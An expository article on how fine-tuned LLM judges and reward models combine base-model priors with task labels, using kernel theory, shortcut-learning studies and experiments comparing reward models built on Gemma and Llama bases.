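# How much of a fine-tuned judge's verdict comes from pretraining and how much from its task labels

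## Fine-tuned judges and the two sources of a verdict

A judge is a language model that scores texts, compares them, or sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable, and its output is called a verdict. Developers use judges to evaluate other models' answers, to guide their training, and to grade work that would otherwise take experts many hours. A general-purpose model can judge from a written instruction alone, but in a specialised field its verdicts often differ from those of experts. Developers commonly address this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on cases that experts have already scored. Its verdicts then have two sources, the knowledge and tendencies it had from earlier training and what it learned from the expert scores.

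Suppose a hospital wants to check a medical chatbot's diagnostic reasoning. Its physicians score 300 answers against a rubric, an engineer fine-tunes an open model on those scores, and the resulting judge scores thousands of answers that no physician will read. The figure of 300 is realistic, because *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats 200 to 500 human-labelled samples as what a practitioner can quickly collect for a new domain. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge, PrecepTron, built from the open model Qwen3-32B. One of its tasks, a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, had only 93 scored responses for training. On other cases, the share of the judge's scores that fell within 10% of the physicians' rose from 46% to 61%.

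Those 93 responses covered only two clinical cases. The test used different cases with different diagnoses, so the scores can hardly have taught the model the medicine that the test required. Most of that knowledge must have come from the base model (the model before fine-tuning), with some help from the rubric in the prompt. The 93 scores could plausibly have taught the model how these physicians used the scale, such as how much credit they gave for a half-supported diagnosis or how readily they gave full marks.

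### Generative judges and reward models

A generative judge writes its verdict as text. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the usual version as

$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \rightarrow (C, \hat{V})$$

The judge reads a question $Q$ and two responses, may write some reasoning $C$, and names the better response, $\hat{V}$. Other generative judges, such as PrecepTron, read a single answer and write a score. Fine-tuning raises the probability the model gives to the correct verdict text. When that text includes reasoning, developers commonly sample it from a stronger "teacher" model and sort the samples by whether they reach the labelled verdict, so the judge can learn some of the teacher's habits along with the labels.

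A reward model gives each answer a single number. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, developers add a small linear layer, the scalar head, to a language model. The head turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into a score $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The training data are usually pairs in which somebody preferred one answer, $y_c$ (chosen), to another, $y_r$ (rejected). The Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons translates the two scores into a probability:

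$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.69 if both answers get the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change it. The raw scores of answers to different prompts are therefore not comparable.

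The formula includes only which answer won, not why, so relying on any feature that tends to separate winners from losers will lower the loss. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the reward model may give those traits more weight everywhere, even where they are irrelevant.

The boundary between the two forms is not strict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses "generative reward model" for a judge that writes a critique and then a score. But a generative judge can already produce verdicts before fine-tuning, whereas a new scalar head gives no sensible scores until it is trained, and this difference matters for tracing a verdict to its source. A reward model instead takes internal features from its base model, some of which the head can learn to use more easily than others.

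### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and probes

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and lets training adjust all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freezes those weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the tuned model computes with

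$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. (A constant factor scales the product.) With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the rank that Buckley and colleagues chose, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins at exactly the base model.

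LoRA's low rank restricts the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change, so it does not by itself show that LoRA preserves more of the base model's judgement than full fine-tuning does. Buckley and colleagues hypothesise that a short LoRA run limits how far the weights can move. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so their results are not interchangeable.

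A probe leaves the language model unchanged. It is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a text. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns a frozen model into a judge by training a linear probe on its last-token activations for 450 responses. The labels used to train a linear probe can only affect how it weighs features that the base model already computes.

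### Prior and task labels

The prior is the base model's tendency to judge one way before it is trained on any task labels. The task labels are the human or reference verdicts that developers use to fine-tune the judge for its domain. Sometimes another model writes these labels, as GPT-4 did in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023). GPT-4's leanings then count as part of the labels' effect, because they did not come from the base model.

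The most direct way to observe a prior is to run the base model as a zero-shot judge, with a prompt but no task labels. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open models on shopping-chatbot replies that people had rated from 1 to 5. The human toxicity ratings were mostly 4 and 5, the harmless end of the scale, while the two Qwen models mostly gave 1 and 2. Llama 3.1 8B partly inverted the scale. Reversing its scores raised its agreement with the human ratings from −0.54 to 0.39 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

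Such readings depend heavily on the prompt. The same Llama model reached 0.64 when it was given the annotators' full guideline instead of a short rubric. A zero-shot verdict therefore shows the prior under one wording, and a poor verdict may occur more because the model misread the scale than because it lacked knowledge. Part of what fine-tuning appears to teach could just be which end of the scale is which.

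Not everything in the prior comes from pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Most models used as judges are then trained further to follow instructions, suit human preferences and refuse harmful requests. *HelpSteer3-Preference* starts its scalar reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Zhu and colleagues start from Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. If such a model favours polite, thorough answers, the cause may be preference labels its developer collected rather than the corpus.

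Many experiments swap one finished model for another, which changes both stages at once. They can show that a judge's tendency was already in its base model, but not which stage produced it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) varied pretraining alone by pretraining the same architecture from scratch five times with different random seeds.

### Inherited or label-taught, valid criterion or shortcut

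Both the base model and the task labels can give a judge valid criteria or shortcuts, so the origin of a tendency doesn't settle whether it belongs in a verdict. A valid criterion is something the label is meant to measure, such as whether a diagnosis is right. A shortcut, such as the length of the answer, predicts the label in some data but isn't what the label is meant to measure.

A judge fine-tuned on few labels often needs the knowledge it inherited from pretraining, so this prior is not necessarily a source of error. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports on judges of search results that had 64 to 256 training examples each. They did better on two test collections from the corpus their base ranker was trained on than on a third from outside it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning without reference answers pushes a judge towards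 its pretrained knowledge, which helps where that knowledge is sound and harms where it is missing. Judges also inherit shortcuts from their base models. Singh and colleagues list length, style and the order of the two answers among the known biases of zero-shot judges.

Labels can teach a standard that no base model could know in advance. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on about 3,900 graded answers from two computer-science exams, and the tuned models matched or outperformed a human grader. Before fine-tuning, a short "harsh assistant" preamble raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 points out of 35 on one of the exams. After fine-tuning, harsh preambles changed the five tuned models' error by at most 0.32 points. Labels can also teach a shortcut. The judges in *Auditing Failure Attribution*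 (2026) learned to locate an AI agent's mistake partly from where the agent's written reasoning stops.

| | Valid criterion | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited** (present in the base model before any task label) | A search-relevance judge benefits from its base ranker's familiarity with the kind of text | A zero-shot judge favours the longer answer |
| **Label-taught** (absent until fine-tuning on the task labels) | An exam grader learns how much partial credit the course's own markers give | A failure-attribution judge learns to depend on where the reasoning stops |

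The cells classify tendencies, and one judge can have tendencies in several cells. Labels can also strengthen a preference the judge already had from pretraining, so that preference belongs partly in each row. The column depends on the judge's purpose. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron reproduces the preferences and biases of the physicians who scored its training data. If those physicians were lenient, leniency is a valid criterion for a judge meant to repeat their study, but an error for one meant to assess whether the medicine was right.

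### Why agreement with held-out labels cannot tell the four apart

According to *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading of legal answers, language-technology researchers treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade and validate it by how well the two agree. They usually hold back some of the labelled cases from training and count how often the grader matches the human grade on them. Because these cases have the same scorers and the same sorts of question and answer as the training cases, a shortcut that worked in training will also work in the test.

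In an invented test of 100 pairs of answers, the physicians preferred the longer answer 80 times. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets 80 pairs right, and so does a judge that assesses the medical content and errs on a fifth of pairs regardless of length. But on the 20 pairs where the physicians preferred the shorter answer, the first judge gets none right and the second gets about 16.

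Even that finding would determine only the column of the table. The length judge may have favoured long answers before it was trained on any labels, or it may have learned this preference from a similar imbalance in its training pairs. The score of 80 is consistent with both explanations. To determine the row, someone has to examine the base model, or train again with other labels or from another base model.

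Statistics such as κ, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, catch some shortcuts that accuracy misses. When Buckley and colleagues stopped balancing their training data across low, middle and high scores, accuracy on one task barely changed, but κ fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge had drifted towards the most common scores. However, κ doesn't detect a shortcut that tracks the labels case by case. In the invented test, with the order of the answers balanced, both judges have a κ of 0.6.

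Eisenstein and colleagues found the same problem in real reward models. For each task, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs, and held-out accuracy was nearly identical across them. Yet on both tasks that used preference data, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new answers was best. The labels did not fully determine those choices, and the pretraining run helped determine them.

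These differences appear under domain shift, when the cases a judge is used on differ from those it was trained on. Singh and colleagues distinguish shifts in the questions from shifts in the responses. At the hospital, the questions shift when the judge moves from cardiology to dermatology, and the responses shift when a new version of the chatbot pads every answer. Once length no longer tracks quality, the judge that relies on length falls towards 50 correct verdicts out of 100, while a judge that assesses the medical content can stay near 80.

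A fine-tuned judge can pick up a shortcut from pretraining or from its task labels, so a test for the shortcut has to allow for both. Buckley and colleagues tested whether PrecepTron gave higher marks to responses written in the style of an AI. They retrained it on human-written responses only, compared the two versions, and found no evidence of the shortcut. This method can reveal a preference learned from the AI-written examples, but a preference inherited from pretraining could remain in both versions. Detecting that requires comparing the judge's scores with those of the base model and the physicians, which the team also plotted.

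## What theory says about splitting a verdict between base model and labels

Comparing a tuned judge with its base model, as the PrecepTron team did, shows how far fine-tuning moved each score, but not why a few dozen labels change the verdict on one new case and barely affect the verdict on another. The simplest theory that could explain this difference assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the judge's scores vary linearly with the change.

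### A formula for the tuned verdict

Suppose the verdict is a single number $f(x)$ for a case $x$, positive for "acceptable" and negative for "unacceptable". In a generative judge, it could be the log-probability of the word "acceptable" minus that of "unacceptable". The base model has weights $\theta_0$ and gives the case a score of $f_0(x)$. If training moves the weights only slightly, to $\theta$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new score:

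$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f_0(x)$ has one entry for each weight, equal to the rate at which the score of $x$ changes as that weight increases.

Gradient descent builds the change in the weights out of the training cases' own gradients. The loss on a training case $x_i$ depends on the weights only through the score $f(x_i)$, so each step adds some multiple of that case's gradient. If the gradients stay roughly as they were in the base model, the total change is $\sum_i a_i \nabla f_0(x_i)$ for some numbers $a_i$, and substituting it into the expansion gives

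$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad k(x, x') = \nabla f_0(x) \cdot \nabla f_0(x')$$

The function $k$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two cases are. It is large if the weight changes that raise one case's score also raise the other's, and near zero if those changes barely affect the other's score.

The numbers $a_i$ follow from the labels. If training continues until the judge reproduces every label, then $f(x_i) = y_i$ for each training case, which makes as many equations as unknowns. Write $X$ for the training cases, $y$ for their labels and $K$ for the table of similarities among the training cases. Solving the equations gives

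$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x, X)\, K^{-1} \big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

The bracket contains the base model's errors on the training cases. $K^{-1}$ adjusts for overlap among those cases, so that ten near-copies of one answer don't count ten times. The term $k(x, X)$ applies the corrections to the new case in proportion to how closely it resembles each training case.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state two conditions for this kind of behaviour: the scores must change almost linearly with the weights, and the gradients must stay close to their starting values. The closed formula also needs a squared-error loss, small steps of plain gradient descent and training to an exact fit. If a developer stops training early or penalises large changes, the scores move only part of the way to the labels. Under other losses, including the Bradley-Terry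 loss, the sum over training cases still holds, but the $a_i$ have no simple expression.

The theory began with networks that start from random weights. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) showed that the linear description becomes exact as the width of such a network approaches infinity. Before training, a random network's output contains no information about the task. A pretrained model with a suitable prompt may already do the task fairly well, so Malladi and colleagues added the base model's output, the $f_0(x)$ at the front of the formula, to the kernel's prediction.

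### One label and three new cases

In an invented example, an engineer tunes the hospital's judge on a single case. The base model gives a tersely written answer about chest pain a score of −0.4, and the physicians label it acceptable, +1. The case has a similarity of 1 with itself. For any test case that the base model also scores at −0.4, the formula becomes

$$f(x) = -0.4 + k(x, x_1) \times \big(1 - (-0.4)\big) = -0.4 + 1.4\, k(x, x_1)$$

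| Test case | Similarity to the training case | Base score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: another terse, sound answer about chest pain | 0.9 | −0.4 | +0.86 |
| Unrelated: a long, sound answer about a rash | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.26 |
| Alike only in style: a terse, wrong answer about a rash | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.30 |

The judge now accepts the sound answer about chest pain. It still wrongly rejects the long answer about the rash, because the label had too little effect on that case to correct the base model's mistake. It also accepts the wrong answer about the rash, which the base model had rejected, because that answer's terse style made it resemble the training case.

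These are the two failures to expect under domain shift. The error on the long answer is inherited from the base model, and the labeled cases are too dissimilar to correct it. The error on the terse answer comes from the label, since the base model did not make it, but the error spread through a similarity that the judge inherited. This single label flips any case with a similarity above about 0.29 to acceptable, whatever the similarity consists of.

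One more label can correct the flipped verdict. Suppose the physicians also reject a terse, wrong answer about a rash (−1). The base model scores this answer at −0.4, and its similarity to the first training case is 0.5. If the terse test case has a similarity of 0.9 to the rash answer, its score drops from +0.30 to −0.83. The near case has a similarity of 0.5 to the rash answer, and its score falls only from +0.86 to +0.77. A different base model could also prevent the error. With one that gave the terse answers a similarity of only 0.1 to the first training case, the original label would have left the wrong answer at −0.26.

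### The prior enters twice

Regrouping the formula puts everything that depends on the labels into one term:

$$f(x) = \Big[f_0(x) - k(x, X) K^{-1} f_0(X)\Big] + k(x, X) K^{-1} y$$

For the near case in the example, the calculation is 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × 1. The second product depends on the base model as well as the labels, because the weight of 0.9 is a property of the base model. The two products therefore can't be read as the base model's share and the labels' share. The prior supplies both the starting verdict and the measure of which cases resemble each other, and the labels affect a new case only through that resemblance.

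The base model can affect the verdict of a reward model with a new scalar head only through the second route. If the head's weights start at zero, $f_0$ is zero for every answer and the formula reduces to $k(x, X) K^{-1} y$. If they start at random values, the first scores are noise. Either way, the base model provides no starting verdict, but it still determines how far each label's influence spreads.

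Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, work out what the similarity consists of in such a model. For a single output score, their result is

$$k(x, x') = \big(\phi_0(x) \cdot \phi_0(x') + 1\big) + v_0^\top J(x) J(x')^\top v_0$$

Here $\phi_0(x)$ stands for the activations that the head reads, $v_0$ for the head's starting weights, and $J(x)$ for the rates at which those activations respond to the weights below the head. If $v_0$ is zero, the last term vanishes. At the start of training, the labels then spread only between cases with similar final activations, which is the same similarity a linear probe relies on. (A reward model trained on pairs compares differences between activations, and the constant 1 cancels.)

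The last term can stay small even when the head starts at random values. On a small dataset of sentence pairs, Tomihari and Sato estimated that it contributed about 20% of the change due to training under full fine-tuning and less than 0.1% under LoRA. By this estimate, a LoRA-tuned reward model would begin training much like a probe. But the estimate comes from one step of the linear theory, and once the head's weights have grown, the activations start to change too.

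### When real fine-tuning follows the formula

Malladi and colleagues tested the account on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, using 14 text-classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. They fine-tuned the model on each task and also solved the task directly with the kernel. The kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks, and 8 of those met the team's criteria for kernel behaviour. These hand-set criteria were fairly loose. For example, the linear version of the model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

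The kernel matched fine-tuning much more closely on some tasks than on others. On film-review sentiment with 64 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.7% and the kernel 89.2%, up from a zero-shot accuracy of 79.0%. On sorting questions by type, fine-tuning reached 93.2% and the kernel only 77.8%. Adding labels had no consistent effect on the gap. Between 16 and 512 examples per label, it shrank from 24 points to 9 on question types but grew from 6 points to 11 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

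The team's theorem suggests that the formula should hold when the base model, given a suitable prompt, can already nearly do the task, because fine-tuning then has little left to change. A clear prompt therefore matters, and the team blames several of the failures on awkward ones, such as the lone colon used for question types. A new random classification head breaks the condition because its first outputs are unrelated to the task. When the team used one instead of a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3. The explanation is incomplete, since the kernel did poorly on two sentence-pair tasks where the base model was well above chance and coped with two others where it was close to chance.

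RoBERTa-base is far smaller than the models that developers now tune as judges. The evidence on larger models mostly concerns the second condition, that the gradients change little during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on financial sentiment for up to 50 epochs. The cosine similarity between the kernel before and during training stayed at about 0.998 to 0.999 at ordinary learning rates, but training diverged at an extreme one. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes a related check on LLaMA-3-8B. However, cosine similarity ignores overall size, so it stays high even if every entry in the kernel grows by the same factor.

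For many purposes, a weaker condition may be enough, namely that one training example's relative influence on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland found that this holds for language models, according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025). If so, the base model's similarities between cases can indicate which ones a label will affect, even where the formula gets the size of the change wrong.

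Developers can also push training towards the linear regime by penalising distance from the base weights. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* and derived a bound on how far the tuned model can then differ from its linear version. Their proofs assume squared error and gradient descent, while their experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa with a different loss and optimiser. On film-review sentiment, a fairly strong penalty cut the distance from the base weights from 2.52 to 0.34 and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. But the gap between the tuned model's outputs and the linear version's fell only from 2.79 to 2.30, and with the four weakest penalties it was larger than with no penalty. Staying near the base weights is therefore not enough to make the formula accurate.

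### When training distorts the features

If training changes the features inside the model, a judge can fail in a way the linear formula doesn't capture. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this problem feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

This happens even in a simple judge. Each case consists of two numbers, the evidence from cardiology and the evidence from dermatology, and the correct score is their sum. The base model already computes that sum as its only internal feature, and a new head multiplies the feature by a weight that starts at zero. Every training case is from cardiology, so its dermatology number is zero. A linear probe, which trains only the head, raises the weight to 1 and then scores both fields correctly.

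Full fine-tuning adjusts the feature and the head together. The feature's weight on cardiology rises, because that also reduces the loss, while its weight on dermatology gets no gradient and stays at 1. With very small steps, training ends with a head weight of about 0.79 and a cardiology weight of about 1.27, whose product is 1. The judge is then perfect on cardiology but gives dermatology evidence only 79% of the correct weight. The linear formula would have predicted the full weight, as for the probe.

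Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good and the new cases lie partly outside the directions that the training data cover, fine-tuning has an error on the new cases at every point of training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. They also compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts in image classification. On images like the training data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%, but on the shifted images fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. Fine-tuning still did better on two of the shifted test sets, both built to resemble the training data closely.

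Their remedy is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune everything. Because the head starts in roughly the right place, fine-tuning changes the features less. This raised accuracy on the shifted images to 68.9% and on the familiar ones to 85.7%.

Tomihari and Sato later tested the idea on language, using RoBERTa on 13 text datasets. They found that training the head first again led to smaller feature changes and better results on both familiar and shifted data. They add a second reason for the effect. Training the head alone makes its weights much larger, so a small change in the features is enough to move the output. The larger weights also make the model overconfident, but they could mostly correct this by rescaling the outputs.

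*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) applies the argument to reward models because developers commonly give them a randomly initialised head. It proposes keeping the original text-generating head too and training both heads on the same activations, so that the activations remain useful for writing text. A generative judge needs no new head, so it should be less prone to this problem, though fine-tuning can still change its features.

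### Which feature the judge picks when the labels allow several

If every good answer in the training set is also long, a judge can fit the labels by assessing quality or by measuring length. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether the base model's features predict which of two such strategies a model learns in fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned several language models to classify sentences as grammatical or not, a simple kind of judging. In each of 20 datasets, a target feature (such as subject-verb agreement) always determined the label, and a spurious feature (such as sentence length or a certain word) accompanied it. They then varied the share of counterexamples, ungrammatical sentences with the spurious feature, from none to half of the training data and recorded the smallest share at which the model classified almost perfectly.

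They also measured each feature's extractability, meaning how easily a classifier can learn to detect it from the pretrained model's representations. Their measure was minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to someone who has those representations. It is low if a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed (rank correlation −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5). For some pairs in which the target feature was easier to extract, the models learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

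A shortcut that a judge picks up this way comes from both the labels and the base model. The labels taught the judge to reward length, since the base model need not have favoured long answers beforehand. But the judge learned to reward length rather than quality because the base model made length easier to detect. This can happen even in a reward model that has no starting verdict. In the example of the terse answers, the physicians' second label acted as a counterexample because it separated the style of the answer from its soundness.

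Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes the choice. Related results mostly agree with theirs. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), a concurrent study by another group, fine-tuned RoBERTa models on ambiguous data and found that pretraining can teach a preference for linguistic features over surface ones, but only with a great deal of text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' finding to reinforcement learning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) recounts Hermann and Lampinen's finding that, when two features were equally predictive, image models typically preferred the one that was easier to extract before training. Sometimes the models preferred an easier feature to a more predictive one.

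*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that the measure doesn't carry over easily to models that learn from examples in the prompt, so it may not predict what a prompted judge will favour. The measure also has to be taken on the base model, because a feature that is easy to extract from a tuned judge is not necessarily one the judge uses. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) trained small models on synthetic data and found that some spurious features remained easy to extract even when they were unrelated to the label.

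### Why there is no single percentage

The labels work through the base model's similarities and features, so their effect depends on which base model they meet. Invented accuracies for two base models, each with and without fine-tuning on the same labels, make the consequence concrete:

| | No labels | With labels | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base model | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Strong base model | 70 | 88 | 18 |
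| Gain from the stronger base | 20 | 28 | |

The strong tuned judge is 38 points better than the weak untuned one. If the developer improves the base model first and then adds labels, the base gets credit for 20 points and the labels for 18. In the opposite order, the base gets 28 and the labels 10. The 8-point difference comes from combining the stronger base with the labels, and nothing in the four numbers makes one order more correct than the other.

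The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each component's contribution over the possible orders of adding them. It gives the labels (10 + 18) / 2 = 14 points and the base (20 + 28) / 2 = 24, which add up to 38. This is a reasonable convention if someone needs a single split, and a developer could use it to report that labels contributed 37% of the gain. But the rule requires the 8 shared points to be divided equally, so the split doesn't show where they came from.

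The split also depends on the reference model and the test set. Suppose the developer had chosen a better reference model, one that scores 64 without labels and 80 with them. The strong judge still scores 70 and 88, but the Shapley split now gives 17 points to the labels and 7 to the base. The labels' share rises from 37% to 71%, although the judge is the same. A different test set could also change the share, since labels that help in cardiology may do nothing in dermatology.

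Narrower questions do have definite answers. For one base model, one set of labels and one case, the difference $f(x) - f_0(x)$ is how far fine-tuning moved the score. A developer can also keep the labels fixed, swap the base model and measure what changes.

### Verdicts that both sources support

Even the difference from the base score can mislead, because a tuned verdict that matches the zero-shot verdict may still depend on the labels. Suppose the base model scores both a training case and a similar test case at +0.4, the physicians label the training case +1, and the similarity is 0.9. The tuned score of the test case is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.94. The judge accepts the answer before and after fine-tuning, so a count of changed verdicts misses the labels' effect. If the physicians had labelled the training case −1, the test case would have scored −0.86 and the judge would have rejected it.

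Such a verdict is overdetermined, meaning either source alone would have produced it. The judge still accepts the answer if the label is removed. It also accepts the answer, with a score of 0.86, if the label is kept and both starting scores are lowered to −0.4. An experimenter who tried only one of these changes could wrongly conclude that the source they changed didn't matter.

Looking at scores instead of accept-or-reject verdicts helps, but not always. If the base model had already scored both cases at +1, the label would have left no error to correct and the test score would not have moved. A reversed label would still have pulled it down to −0.8. By contrast, a test case with a base score of +0.4 and a similarity of only 0.05 to that first training case would end at 0.43 with the original label and 0.33 with the reversed one, so its verdict rests on the base model. A comparison with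 the zero-shot judge shows no change of verdict in either example, so the share of verdicts that fine-tuning changed is only a lower bound on the share that depends on the labels.

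## Training on the same labels from different base models

Fine-tuning different base models on the same labels can reveal influence from the base model that a before-and-after comparison misses. A researcher fine-tunes two base models on the same preference pairs with the same recipe, then gives both judges the same new cases. If the judges disagree, the cause must be a difference between the base models or chance in training, since the labels were the same. Repeating each run with other random seeds shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

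Comparing judges trained from different base models can't isolate the effect of tendencies the base models share. If both models favoured long answers before fine-tuning, both judges may still favour them afterwards, and the comparison won't reveal that the preference came from pretraining. Agreement between the judges is therefore no evidence that a tendency came from the labels.

### Ten public reward models

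The best-known experiment that trains reward models on the same labels from different base models grew out of a survey of existing reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and there are about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. The method ranks every possible one-token answer without sampling.

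The team applied this method to ten reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a standard test of such judges. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 models. The team compared rankings rather than raw scores because the models' average scores ranged from about −30 to +17. Two models from the same developer ranked tokens very differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of computer code. The 2025 paper attributes the difference in the lowest-ranked tokens to different training objectives, harmlessness for the Gemma model and helpfulness for the Llama model. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models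 were trained on the same preference data, which makes the base model a likelier cause.

The 2026 paper also reports that the choice of base model, considered alone, explained 27% of the variance in how closely the ten models' rankings agreed. When Christian and colleagues added leaderboard position, developer and size to the regression in 2025, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of that effect, and the base model fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p < 0.10). Their best-fitting regression kept both factors, with a coefficient of 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the base model. The factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and held the three highest places, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion.

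In the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues looked for a more specific difference, using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of human values. Agency covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The same ten models ranked 263 words from this dictionary, rather than the full vocabulary, as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

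On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, a little under half a standard deviation). The preference is relative, because on average the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Llama model still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while those of a Gemma model included five communion words and no agency words.

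The negative questions help rule out the possibility that a model simply gives higher scores to familiar words, since such a model would rank the same words highly as both the best and the worst thing. For agency and communion, the difference between the families reversed on the negative questions, as we would expect if the families differed in values. The team also tested five moral categories from another dictionary, and only care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, so those results are weaker evidence about values.

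Word familiarity seems to have some effect on scores. In the 2025 data, more common words got higher scores in most of the ten models. After the team controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in eight models for the "worst thing" question but in only two for the "best thing" question. Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the base model. The preference labels could also have favoured answers in common words, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

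### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, their base models should already show it. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same pattern as in the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. The pattern also appeared in the versions that had only been pretrained. This last result is the main evidence that the difference began in pretraining, because the reward models all started from instruction-tuned models.

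The team then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model $\pi_1$ to earn a high reward $r$ while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. The ideal result is a model $\pi_2$ with

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_1(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x, y)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

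$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The formula works for almost any two models, even if neither was trained from the other, as with Gemma and Llama, and gives the reward that would have turned one into the other.

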